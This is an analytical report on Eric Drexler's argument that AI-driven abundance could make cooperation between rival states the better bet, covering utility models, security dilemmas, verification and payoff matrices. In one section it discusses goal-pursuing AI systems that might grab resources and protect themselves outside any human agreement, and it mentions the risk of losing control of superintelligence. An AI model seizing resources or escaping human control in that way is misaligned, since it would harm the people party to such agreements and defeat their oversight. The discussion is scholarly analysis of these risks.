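# Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia": the argument that AI abundance makes cooperation the better bet

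## What Drexler proposed

Paretotopian goal alignment is Eric Drexler's argument that advanced artificial intelligence could enlarge the world's resources so much that competing states and companies would gain more from sharing the growth than from fighting over it. This could change what rivals want from one another. Drexler calls futures in which nearly everyone gains "Paretotopian", and he wants governments to work out how to reach one before events force them to choose. "Alignment" here refers to the goals of people and institutions. In most writing about AI, it means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, which is a separate problem but one that can't be ignored in assessing this argument.

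Drexler made his name as a theorist of nanotechnology. In *About the Author*, he traces his work on molecular engineering to a 1981 paper; his doctoral research at MIT became the book *Nanosystems*. He later held a senior fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and now studies the geopolitics of AI at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation. His early work is one reason he expects so much growth. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his synthesis of two years of articles on AI, he writes that manufacturing with atomic precision could change industry as deeply as digital circuits changed computing, though he grants that the prospect currently lacks credibility. The case for cooperation requires very large growth but doesn't depend on that technology, because ordinary automation pushed far enough would be sufficient.

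### A Pareto standard with room for losers

Economists use the term Pareto improvement, after Vilfredo Pareto, for a change that leaves at least one party better off and no party worse off. Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, each hold 50 hectares of a 100-hectare valley. While the valley stays the same size, the division is zero-sum, since one neighbour can gain land only if the other loses the same amount. If they drain a marsh and add 20 hectares, they can hold 60 each and both gain. A split of 70 to 50 is also a Pareto improvement, since Ana gains and Ben loses nothing. A split of 75 to 45 is not, because Ben loses 5 hectares, even though the valley has more land in total.

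The first division is zero-sum in hectares but not necessarily in welfare. If Ben has only a few fields left, losing one may hurt him more than it helps Ana. Their interests still conflict, and Drexler wants to reduce that conflict.

Two neighbours can easily apply the strict Pareto test, but a country hardly can, because almost any large change leaves somebody worse off, and one loser is enough to fail the test. A cheap cure for diabetes would fail because it would hurt the firms that sell insulin. Drexler therefore uses a looser standard. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at the 2018 London meeting of EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, he described futures that "more or less everyone" would strongly prefer. His August 2024 article of the same title defines Paretotopian outcomes as accessible futures that a wide range of today's actors would strongly prefer,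 with "almost" in brackets before both "everyone is better off" and "no one is worse off".

Under Drexler's revision, a few people may lose, but the rest must gain a lot. Ana and Ben's 70–50 split passes the textbook test but fails Drexler's, because Ben gains nothing and has no reason to help bring it about. The diabetes cure leaves a few people worse off, so it fails the textbook test, but it passes Drexler's because everyone else gains a lot.

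It matters who the word "almost" leaves out, however. A disgruntled nuclear power could wreck the arrangement, but a single disgruntled manufacturer could not. If the standard counted only those with the power to block the arrangement, it would describe a bargain among the strong. Drexler plainly means more than that. In the 2018 talk, he hopes for policies that would be acceptable to the American military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires, and would also make the rural poor well-off.

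Another difficulty is that the definition compares a future with the present. In a note to the 2024 article, Drexler accepts that any future of great technological capability will bring deep disruption, and he calls it moot whether any realistic future, taken whole, is better than the present. If the present can't be preserved, a government's preference for the shared future over today's world is not enough to show that it would choose that future. It may prefer a third future, in which it wins, to both.

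The more recent term "viatopia" sounds similar but means something different. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote a short essay on it in January 2026, and Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Such a state is a useful goal when nobody knows what the best future looks like. MacAskill lists material abundance and the ability to avoid war among the things such a society might need, so the two ideas overlap. But he judges a society by which futures it can still reach, while Drexler judges a future by how today's actors would rank it. A world where everyone was rich but institutions could never change again might satisfy nearly everyone alive without being a viatopia.

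### From "paretotopia" to "paretotropism"

The idea has shifted somewhat since 2018. In the London talk, Drexler predicted that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd, because in a future of great abundance everyone would know such fights were worthless. He is more careful in the 2024 article, where he spells out the model of two parties dividing a stock of resources, adds the condition that people must understand the prospect in advance, and largely sets security aside. In the later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, abundance is one component among several, and Drexler claims only that it can "blunt incentives for existential gambles", which is easier to defend than his prediction about the South China Sea.

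Between the talk and the article, Drexler published a long technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which supplied the account of AI on which the political argument rests. The term "Paretotopian" did not catch on through the report, and it appears in none of the section titles. The report comes closest in a passage on security, which contains recognisably the same idea without the label. There, Drexler wonders whether the interests of powerful, risk-averse actors might align well enough to produce "widely-approved outcomes".

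In the report, Drexler thanks Mark Miller, among others. Miller is a computer scientist who works on smart contracts and secure distributed computing. He used "paretotopia" for a while but gave it up because the word "implies a state that can be reached", according to *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, the notes of a seminar that he and the economist Robin Hanson gave at the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. He preferred "paretotropism", modelled on phototropism, the tendency of plants to grow towards light. When somebody at the seminar asked who had coined "paretotopia", the person who answered assumed it was Drexler. This is weak evidence that Drexler coined it, though nobody there suggested anyone else.

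Besides the suffix, Miller contributed a chart with Alice's welfare on the vertical axis, Bob's on the horizontal, and a dot for the current state of the world. Moves up and to the right benefit both. In the neighbouring regions, one of them gains more than the other loses, so total welfare rises, but each can expect the other to resist, and expecting a fight can provoke a first strike. Even in the region where both gain, Miller expects trouble near the edges, where one party gets nearly all the gains, because people reject very small shares. That leaves a cone in the middle, and reaching it may require passing through a stage where one party is temporarily ahead and tempted to stop cooperating. Miller proposes contracts, escrow, reputation and the rule of law as ways to get through that stage.

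So far this fits with Drexler, but the steps differ in size. Foresight Institute's *What to Expect From This Game*, the overview chapter of a book Miller wrote with Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson, describes voluntary exchanges that gradually move civilisation in directions that suit more people. Drexler's argument about resources requires nearly the opposite. In the 2024 article, he says that decision-makers must face what is in effect a single choice about a very large expansion, and that a series of small decisions is not equivalent. People bargaining over this year's few per cent of growth are again competing over shares. It would therefore be a mistake to treat paretotropism as the gentle route to paretotopia, because gradual steps involve the kind of bargaining that abundance was supposed to make less contentious.

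### AI as something people direct

Drexler bases his argument on the kind of AI that developers already build, which is systems that perform tasks with limited time and resources. He calls these systems services. Many writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, instead imagine a single machine that has its own aims and improves itself until nobody can stop it. Drexler's favourite example of a service is a translation system, which might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives to do its work superbly, but whose task ends when it returns the translated text. As developers add more services, including the service of developing new ones, the collection becomes as general as a human mind, or more so, without any one system running the whole. AI can still speed up its own development, because AI research is also a set of tasks to automate, but the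 improvements go into a shared stock of technology.

Drexler's proposal includes agents, such as self-driving cars, which have to plan and act. But he claims that people will keep control of the large decisions. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a second talk at the same conference, he gave the deliberately uncomfortable example of a military leader who asks AI planners for options that trade battlefield effect against civilian deaths and international opinion, and then picks one. He argues that people with power will not want to hand that choice over, so we should worry more about what they do with AI than about what AI does by itself.

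Drexler argues that AI could make the world richer by increasing what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, build, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. *The Platform* breaks this into five stages. During design, AI helps people turn a vague aim into a specification and proposes alternatives. It speeds up development by building and testing prototypes. For production, it can plan specialised machinery, which Drexler expects to be faster and cheaper than general-purpose robots; he notes that a single existing kind of assembly machine can make more than 300 million units of one product a year. Deployment covers transport, assembly and setup, and adaptation means fixing what goes wrong in use. Since factories and AI systems are themselves complex systems, implementation capacity can be used to build more of it. Drexler thinks this loop, rather than any one invention,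 could raise growth above its historical range of a few per cent a year.

Drexler's picture of AI as services also treats AI systems as tools, so the only parties to a bargain are people and their institutions. If some systems pursue goals of their own, the model has left out a party. Ana and Ben could then agree on everything and still lose the valley to a system that was not part of their agreement. Drexler's reasoning about shares also assumes that each extra hectare matters less the more one has. A system that valued the millionth hectare as highly as the first would have no reason to settle for a reasonable portion.

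Drexler has two replies. The first is that we don't have to build such systems. Animals evolved self-preservation because those without it died out, whereas developers select models for doing tasks well. He accepts that a machine with unbounded goals would tend to grab resources and protect itself, but denies that high capability brings unbounded goals. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he proposes that competing systems suggest plans, others criticise them, and people choose, so that no single component has to be trustworthy. The second reply, from the 2019 report, is that the world could contain hostile systems that appeared anyway if it had already used advanced AI to test its defences against simulated attackers and had put those defences in place.

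These replies help, but both depend on what people do first. Drexler himself says that people may build goal-pursuing entities, and his defences work only if the services come before the dangerous agents and somebody uses the time in between well. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an admiring guide to his work, notes that he says little about when people would want agents. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by a reader who had discussed the model with him at length, calls the ideas important but is sceptical of many of the conclusions.

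The resource model has two human parties and does not yet include artificial agents, an omission that also matters morally. The 2019 report accepts that some artificial agents may deserve to be treated as persons, and proposes that they and humans live under a common framework of law. If some do deserve this, "almost everyone" should presumably include them. Miller and his co-authors count artificial minds among the future players from the start of their book, and warn that these minds may want things very alien to us.

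### What has to be true

Taking it as given that people stay in charge of AI, the case for a Paretotopian turn rests on five premises:

1. AI multiplies total resources many times over, within the period that decision-makers plan for.
2. Decision-makers see this coming before they commit themselves to a fight.
3. With a total that large (a thousandfold increase is Drexler's illustration), getting nearly everything is not much better than getting a reasonable share.
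4. Each side can be secure without dominating the others, because defence has become strong enough to make attack pointless.
5. Analysts prepare the cooperative option early enough for governments to switch to it when their existing policies fail.

The case for cooperation depends on security as well as abundance. If a rival can turn its new wealth into weapons, a government may want 90 per cent of the world's resources just to keep them from the rival, even if it would get little enjoyment from them. Drexler concedes this, and in the 2018 talk he called the security premise "a harder story to tell".

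Timing is also a problem, because Drexler wants leaders to understand the prospect in advance but expects serious policy circles to dismiss it until large changes are happening in front of them. He proposes that experts work out the policies beforehand, in unofficial talks and contingency plans, so that leaders who come late to the idea have something ready to use. Those leaders would have to act after the change becomes obvious but before it is too late to alter course. He doesn't claim to know when that period will come or how long it will last.

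Drexler declines to put odds on any of this. He assumes a good outcome and works backwards to what it would require, remarking that "predictions and odds are for spectators". That is a reasonable way to find options, but a defence ministry choosing whether to spend its one budget preparing for this future or for a race would still need some idea of how likely the premises are. The premise about shares is the easiest to examine, because Drexler argues for it with numbers.

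## Why a much larger total makes shares matter less

Drexler's argument about shares rests on an example in which two parties each hold half of one unit of resources. The total then grows, either by 50 per cent or by a factor of 1,000, and Drexler asks what happens in each case if one party takes 90 per cent.

| Total resources | A 50% share | A 90% share | A 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
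| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 100 |

If the total reaches only 1.5, the party with a 10 per cent share ends up with 0.15, less than a third of the 0.5 it had, and it would fight to prevent that loss. If the total reaches 1,000, the same share is 100, or 200 times its original holding. That party breaks even at fivefold growth, since a tenth of 5 is 0.5. Beyond that point, even this lopsided division leaves both parties richer than they are today.

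The loser may still refuse, because it could have had 500, and Mark Miller's warning that people reject very small shares applies here too. Nothing in the table is a reason for the stronger party to hold back either. Its temptation, measured in units, has grown enormously, since taking 900 instead of 500 gains it 400, when everything the two parties own today adds up to 1. To argue that greed becomes less attractive, Drexler needs an assumption about how much those extra units are worth to whoever gets them.

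### Logarithmic utility

An extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. Economists often describe this with logarithmic utility, U = ln(Q), where Q is the quantity of resources, U is the welfare they bring and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of resources then adds the same amount of welfare, about 0.69. In Drexler's illustration, going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much welfare as going from $100 million to $200 million.

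Moving from a 50 per cent share to a 90 per cent share multiplies a party's holdings by 1.8, whatever the total, so on a logarithmic scale it always adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59. The extra gain from taking the larger share is therefore the same after thousandfold growth as after growth of 50 per cent. The gain from an even split, however, increases with the total. Holding 0.75 instead of 0.5 adds about 0.41, while holding 500 instead of 0.5 adds about 6.91. Taking 90 per cent therefore more than doubles a party's gain in the small expansion but raises it by less than a tenth in the large one.

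Drexler wants to make the stronger claim that the gap between 50 and 90 per cent comes to look small in itself, but he concedes in a footnote that the logarithmic model doesn't show this. He imagines somebody who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. In one scenario the choice is between staying at $100,000 and rising to $200,000; in the other it is between $100 million and $200 million. The model gives both doublings the same value, but most people would care far more about doubling what they have now than about doubling a windfall that had already changed their lives. Drexler concludes that the value of an outcome depends on people's circumstances when they judge it, which is why he insists on a single decision about a single huge change.

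Drexler is in effect assuming a utility curve that flattens faster than a logarithm, such as U = −1/Q. On that curve, going from a 50 to a 90 per cent share adds about 0.59 to utility when the total is 1.5, and less than 0.001 when the total is 1,000. This fits his intuition well, but people's reference points change. Somebody who has lived on $100 million a year for a decade may start to think a second $100 million is worth fighting over.

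### How much risk a grab is worth

Drexler also argues that "greed brings risk". Trying to take nearly everything creates a conflict that a fair offer would have avoided, and he says the expected gain from trying is negative once the risk of conflict is counted. He gives no figures, so the calculation below is this report's own.

Suppose a party can either take a fair split for certain or try for 90 per cent and risk failure. Let F be the welfare it gains from the fair split and L the welfare it loses if the attempt fails, both compared with today. With logarithmic utility, the attempt is worth making if the chance of failure is below 0.59 / (0.59 + F + L). In the table, "linear" means that every unit is worth as much as the one before.

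| Utility, and what failure leaves | Total grows to 1.5 | Total grows to 10 | Total grows to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic; today's holdings | 59% | 20% | 8% |
| Logarithmic; 1% of today's holdings | 10.5% | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Linear; today's holdings | 71% | 47% | 44% |
| Linear; 1% of today's holdings | 45% | 44% | 44% |

If a failed grab merely puts a party back where it started, growth strongly discourages the attempt, lowering the highest acceptable chance of failure from about 59 per cent to 8 per cent. If failure means ruin, that figure is 10.5 per cent with only modest growth and 4.9 per cent with a thousandfold expansion. Even without abundance, then, fear of ruin is almost as strong a deterrent as abundance alone, and states with nuclear weapons have had that fear for decades.

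Drexler's claim that a grab has a negative expected gain therefore holds only when the risk of failure is high enough. With logarithmic utility and thousandfold growth, a government that thought it had a 95 per cent chance of success would still try if failure meant losing only the gains, but the same odds would narrowly deter it if failure meant ruin. A large lead in AI might give a government that much confidence. The calculation also treats the fair split as certain. If the rival might break the agreement later, sharing is worth less, and a grab becomes worthwhile at a higher risk of failure.

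With linear utility, growth stops lowering the acceptable risk quite early. That acceptable risk never falls below about 44 per cent, because 900 units are always worth 1.8 times as much as 500.

### Who would still want more

Drexler has two reasons to think that real preferences are closer to the favourable rows. Some wants can be satisfied, after which more resources add little. And a growing part of what people value is information goods, such as software, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. Both points are sound for household consumption, which his footnote about the $100,000 income also describes. But they may not hold for goals beyond household consumption, such as a ruling party's wish to spread its ideology or a billionaire's wish to settle other planets.

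Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) presents an argument that linear preferences would matter more as people got richer. People usually want several things, and they spend first on those that money satisfies quickly. Once those wants are met, they spend additional money on whichever want gives the most slowly diminishing returns. A want that hardly affects anyone's behaviour today could account for nearly all the spending of someone a million times richer.

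A want that never fades might be altruistic, which would be good news, but Forethought doubts that we can count on altruism. It estimates that billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn. A selfish want that never fades is also coherent. Somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want to keep collecting galaxies.

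Forethought thinks that two parties with linear wants would often have little to offer each other. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, no use of a resource pleases both, and each would rather keep what they have. Trade works much better when wants differ in kind. In one of Forethought's examples, people with ordinary tastes take the whole Milky Way, and a smaller group that wants to create as much happiness as possible takes all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups get nearly everything they hoped for.

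This helps Drexler's case, because a settlement could use a small fraction of the total to please everyone whose wants are easily satisfied, which is most of humanity. The remaining conflict would be among the few whose wants have no ceiling, and they may also be the most willing to fight. Forethought adds a reason to decide early, as Drexler prefers. People who bargain while they are still fairly poor may settle for enough to meet their ordinary wants, but once they are very rich, those wants are already met and only the ones without a ceiling are left to bargain over.

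Growth can't increase the total amount of status, because there is only one first place. Drexler would leave the rankings as they are. He suggests, and says he is serious, that billionaires could stay on top and build starships while the world's poorest people stayed at the bottom with only orbital spacecraft. That would reassure people who are afraid of losing their place. But it offers nothing to a rising power that wants to overtake the leader, and a bargain would be most useful in a contest between a leading state and a rising one.

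Power over other people is an even harder case, because one person can gain more of it only if someone else has less control over their own life. Drexler concedes that the desire for such power "remains problematic" and treats it as part of the security problem. He is probably right to put it there, but it means that the argument from abundance doesn't work for a ruler who mainly wants to dominate.

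### States that compare themselves with rivals

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether states care about their own gains or about gaining more than others. The idea that growth could end the quarrel over shares is also old. In a note to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) quotes a claim from the 1960s that West European states were arguing less about their slices of the pie and more about "increasing the overall size of the pastry". Grieco was defending realism, which holds that states worry about relative gains, meaning who gains more, because no higher authority protects them.

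Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that a government minds a doubling of its rival's wealth half as much as it likes a doubling of its own. If total wealth grows a thousandfold and a failed grab returns both sides to today's holdings, the highest chance of failure the government would accept rises from 8 per cent to about 29 per cent. A government that cared only about the ratio of its wealth to its rival's would gain nothing from an equal split, however large the total, and would try a grab at almost any odds.

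Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more of them. When there are several, a state that turns down a profitable deal with one rival falls behind all the others that go on trading. Drexler's example has two parties, which is the hard case, and the competition between the United States and China over AI is close to that.

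In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Powell built a model in which states' concern about relative gains depends on the constraints they face, rather than assuming that they either do or don't care. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist Steven Miller interprets Powell's later work to mean that how much a state worries about a rival's gains depends on its security environment, including whether attack is easier than defence.

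If that is right, it helps Drexler's case, because governments would care less about who was ahead if defence were reliable. It would also mean that his argument depends mainly on the security premise, with abundance secondary. The dispute was never fully resolved. When Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated it in the *American Political Science Review*, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. Snidal defended his own model against Grieco's criticism with a further proof that the relative-gains problem shrinks as the number of states rises.

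### Things that nobody can share out

Some things people fight over don't grow with the economy. There will be only one Temple Mount, however rich Israelis and Palestinians become. The same can be true of land that isn't holy. Miller gives the example of China and India, which reaffirmed the existing line along their disputed border in 1993. India got less land than it wanted, and he argues that any goodwill that followed was a separate benefit that didn't change that.

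Rivals can still reach a bargain over such things in principle. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that because war destroys resources, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to fighting, even over a prize that nobody can divide. For instance, they could draw lots, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning a war, and avoid the damage. The difficulty, according to Powell, is getting the losing side to keep its word. *Issue Indivisibility*, a short teaching page from Game Theory 101, gives a simpler remedy, in which one side takes the prize and pays the other.

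However, abundance doesn't obviously make such payments more persuasive. With logarithmic utility, a payment that raises the recipient's wealth by 20 per cent adds the same welfare at any level of wealth. If utility flattens faster, the payment adds less welfare the richer the recipient is. The same flattening that makes people care less about their share also makes them harder to persuade with money. Someone with 500 times as much as they need may find it easier to refuse money for a shrine.

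How often this arises is uncertain, because people may call a place indivisible when it isn't. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* draws on evolutionary and cognitive studies of religion to offer a more hopeful view of conflicts over places like Jerusalem and Kashmir, which are usually seen as impossible to divide.

### Is thousandfold growth believable?

Drexler notes that the world economy has typically grown by about 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, and no government plans that far ahead. His argument requires the whole increase to fall within one decision horizon, the period leaders consider when making decisions. At 30 per cent a year, the increase would take 26 years, and some of those leaders might live to see it.

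The statistics show little sign of such growth so far. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent together with the stock market boom that came with it. These figures measure spending and leave out any productivity gains, which Furman thinks are beginning to appear but calls "debatable and not large". In *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, Feng (2026) quotes Furman's forecast that growth in US labour productivity will rise from 1.5 per cent a year to about 2.5. Furman rejects the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Even at 10 per cent a year, output would take more than 70 years to grow a thousandfold.

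This is weak evidence about what happens after AI can do nearly all work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also finds only small effects on productivity, but it reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Its findings therefore can't show what AI would do if firms everywhere used it heavily.

The case for much faster growth depends on whether better AI quickly leads to more physical production. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI systems would improve very fast once they had automated AI research. It notes that people often argue that even human-level AI would lead to growth of more than 30 per cent a year, but says almost nobody has worked out how long such systems would need to develop and build particular technologies.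 The one public exception it could think of is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in a matter of weeks. If each doubling took five weeks, the system would grow about a thousandfold in a year.

That figure concerns only one design for one resource. Other things may run short first, such as minerals or local residents' willingness to tolerate construction. Epoch AI also warns that GDP may be a poor guide to which technologies exist, so knowing whether GDP had risen a thousandfold would not tell us whether the resources rivals fight over had become plentiful.

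Drexler has spent much of his career on this kind of work, showing that a technology is possible before anyone can build it. Epoch AI calls it exploratory engineering. His critics point to his record of predicting when technologies will arrive. According to *Drexler’s Nanotech Forecast* (2022), his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* predicted molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects with atomic precision, within 30 years. They still don't exist. In 1993, according to a record kept by Elon University, he predicted that devices would shrink to molecular size around 2015 and that a million of that era's supercomputers would fit in a pocket. But the web soon fulfilled his prediction of a worldwide hypertext system.

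Drexler's defenders reply that people should read him for what is possible, not for when it will happen, and he now mostly avoids dates. That is a fair defence of his engineering, but it helps the argument about shares less, because timing matters a great deal there and growth that arrives in the 2200s will not calm anyone in the 2030s.

The argument still works if growth falls short of a thousandfold. A tenfold increase would take about nine years at 30 per cent a year. If a failed grab returns a leader to today's holdings, that increase lowers the highest acceptable chance of failure from 59 per cent to 20. Doubt about whether the growth will happen weakens the argument more. A leader who gave thousandfold growth one chance in ten, and otherwise expected the total to grow by 50 per cent, would still find a grab worth trying with up to a 36 per cent chance of failure. If the leader thought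 the two outcomes equally likely, the limit would be about 14 per cent.

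## Whether rivals could reach a deal and trust it

Drexler concedes that abundance doesn't make governments safe. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says that each government also needs to know that its defences would hold and that the other side isn't getting ready to strike. Without that knowledge, two governments may arm against each other even if both would rather share.

### The security dilemma

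Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how this happens. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but before the First World War that navy also threatened German colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If taking a neighbour's land is easier than holding your own, arms races are likely, and in a crisis each side has a reason to strike first. If states can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening others, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by the weapons it buys.

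| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel secure |
| Weapons can be told apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

What leaders believe about weapons matters as much as the weapons themselves. Jervis argues that Europe could have been doubly stable before 1914, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. But its leaders expected whoever attacked to win quickly, so they planned to attack.

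### Defences built in bulk

Drexler wants to move great powers into the doubly stable position, which he calls defensive stability. AI would design defensive systems, and automated industry would build them in enormous numbers. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he says it is misleading to look for technologies that favour defence, because doing so assumes that offensive and defensive weapons exist on a similar scale. Interceptors that usually miss can still protect a city if there are a hundred of them for every missile.

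But there will be a hundred interceptors for every missile only if the other side doesn't build more missiles. Much of the advantage of defence under this plan comes from the agreement, so that advantage can't fully explain why the agreement would be safe to sign. Fast production makes this worse because it could shorten the warning of an arms build-up. Jervis expected peaceful states to get some warning, since offensive weapons take time to build and are hard to hide, but factories that could make interceptors in weeks might make missiles just as fast.

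The plan therefore relies heavily on inspection, of a kind Drexler calls structured transparency, which means revealing agreed facts while keeping other information secret. In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) describes tools such as automatic redaction and limits on what inspectors may ask and how often. For example, an inspection system might scan a rival's depots and report only whether they held more missiles than the treaty allowed.

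Structured transparency addresses a well-known obstacle to arms control, which is that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose secrets an enemy could use. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman concluded that this is the main reason arms control is rare (cited in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). AI looks like a particularly bad case. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are often identical and run through the whole economy. Structured transparency would be valuable if it worked for AI. Drexler acknowledges that reliability and trust are difficult, but on who would verify the verification systems, he says only that confidence can grow from an imperfect start.

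Drexler doesn't offer a detailed design for the defences either. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he says that real defences would be too complex to describe simply, and instead offers what he calls a truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." His example is AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and steps in before anyone can make a pandemic organism. By saying "properly positioned", he assumes most of the problem is already solved, since rivals would have to let each other's monitors in. He admits that intervention on this scale immediately suggests dystopia.

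Nuclear weapons are a further difficulty. Jervis counted defences for cities as mainly offensive, because a state whose cities are safe can attack without fearing retaliation. If one side finished its defences first, the other would be alarmed, so both would have to finish at the same time. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make cities safe from nuclear attack. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a country facing near-perfect missile defences could instead smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory.

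Fearon also thinks AI is unlikely to enable a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, because thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can test beforehand. This helps Drexler's argument. North Korea's nuclear weapons deter far richer states from invading, even though its economy is tiny. If nuclear weapons still deterred richer states after a thousandfold expansion, a nuclear power could let its rival take the larger share without inviting conquest. Its safety would still depend on the threat of retaliation, which Drexler considers fragile, and states without nuclear weapons would get no such protection.

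Timing is also a problem, because Drexler's list of the necessary capabilities that AI should deliver starts with secure software and ends with mass-produced, verifiable defences. Partial progress may not help much in the meantime. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both did best when defence had a strong advantage, but as the advantage shifted towards attack, their welfare fell and then rose again. States starting from a strong offensive advantage could therefore become worse off on their way to safety.

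### The payoff matrix

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler models the choice facing two great powers, A and B, as a game. Each can cooperate, by seeking defensive stability, or try to dominate. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks dominance | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

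The gap between 95 and 100 is small because of the argument about shares. Drexler admits in a note that the gap reflects material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or recovering sacred land. The question marks stand for a contest that either side might win.

Drexler argues that states would cooperate if they were well informed and had "mutual confidence". He thinks they don't because they believe defensive stability is impossible, so an arms race seems to them the only realistic option.

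This doesn't follow from the numbers if the two sides play only once. Suppose that when both seek dominance, each has an even chance of winning, so the contest is worth 0 on average. If B cooperates, A gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking dominance. If B seeks dominance, A gets −100 by cooperating and 0 by seeking it too. A does better by seeking dominance in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 95. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and confidence that B will cooperate doesn't solve it, because A would still gain 5 points by betraying B.

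Drexler could reply that working defences would change the payoffs. If attacking a well-defended state were worth less than 95, neither side would want to attack. That is a good reply, but cooperation would then depend on the defences, rather than on confidence as he argues. His matrix still gives −100 to a state that cooperates alone, which is what it would lose if its defences failed.

### How good verification has to be

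Drexler adds in another note that the path to security must include measures to build confidence. Inspection is the obvious one, and by this report's own calculation it makes a large difference. If inspectors catch a breach with probability p, and a caught breach leads to the contest worth 0, then breaking the deal against a cooperative rival is worth 100 × (1 − p) on average, compared with 95 for keeping it. Mutual cooperation therefore holds once p exceeds 5 per cent.

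That assumes each side is sure the other will cooperate. A side with doubts has to weigh the 95 it gets if the rival cooperates against the chance of an undetected betrayal. Cooperating is the better choice if it thinks the probability that the rival will cooperate is at least 100 × (1 − p) / 95. The last column of the table covers late detection, where the cheat has gained a head start that makes the contest worth 50 to the cheat and −50 to the victim.

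| Chance of catching a breach | Confidence needed, if caught in time | Confidence needed, if caught late |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | No level is enough |
| 50% | 53% | 79% |
| 90% | 11% | 58% |
| 99% | 1% | 53% |

Even mediocre inspection helps a lot if it catches breaches in time. But if breaches are caught late, each side still needs to believe the other is more likely than not to be honest, even when inspection is near-perfect. With the fast factories Drexler describes, a few weeks' delay could be enough for a cheat to build a decisive lead.

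Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They model a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In the game their text describes, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to have those last two figures reversed.) With these payoffs, even without inspection, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same.

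Katzke and Futerman disagree with Drexler's matrix about the value of winning. They rate it barely above a mutual race, because the winner might provoke a war, lose control of its superintelligence or give so much power to a few people that its democracy collapses. Drexler, who expects people to be able to steer advanced AI, gives the winner a payoff of 100. His optimism about controlling AI thus removes one of the best reasons for rivals to hold back.

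The two proposals also differ in what they would control. Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence, and they think inspectors could distinguish such a project from ordinary AI work. They think arms control for AI in general would probably fail, and Drexler's plan is closer to that case because it involves advanced AI throughout industry and defence.

### Better off than what?

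Even with perfect verification to enforce a deal, the rivals would still have to agree on one. Drexler compares the shared future with the present, but negotiators compare an offer with what they expect to get without a deal (their disagreement outcome).

Suppose two rival states each hold 0.5 today and could share Drexler's total of 1,000. Without a deal, the leading state expects to get 800 and its rival 150, with the remaining 50 wasted on their rivalry. The leader would refuse an even split, even though it would become a thousand times richer than it is now, because 500 is less than 800. Both sides would accept only a deal that gives the leader between 800 and 850. The weaker side would still become at least 300 times richer, so abundance would deliver what Drexler promised. But each side's share would depend mostly on how strong it was when they negotiated.

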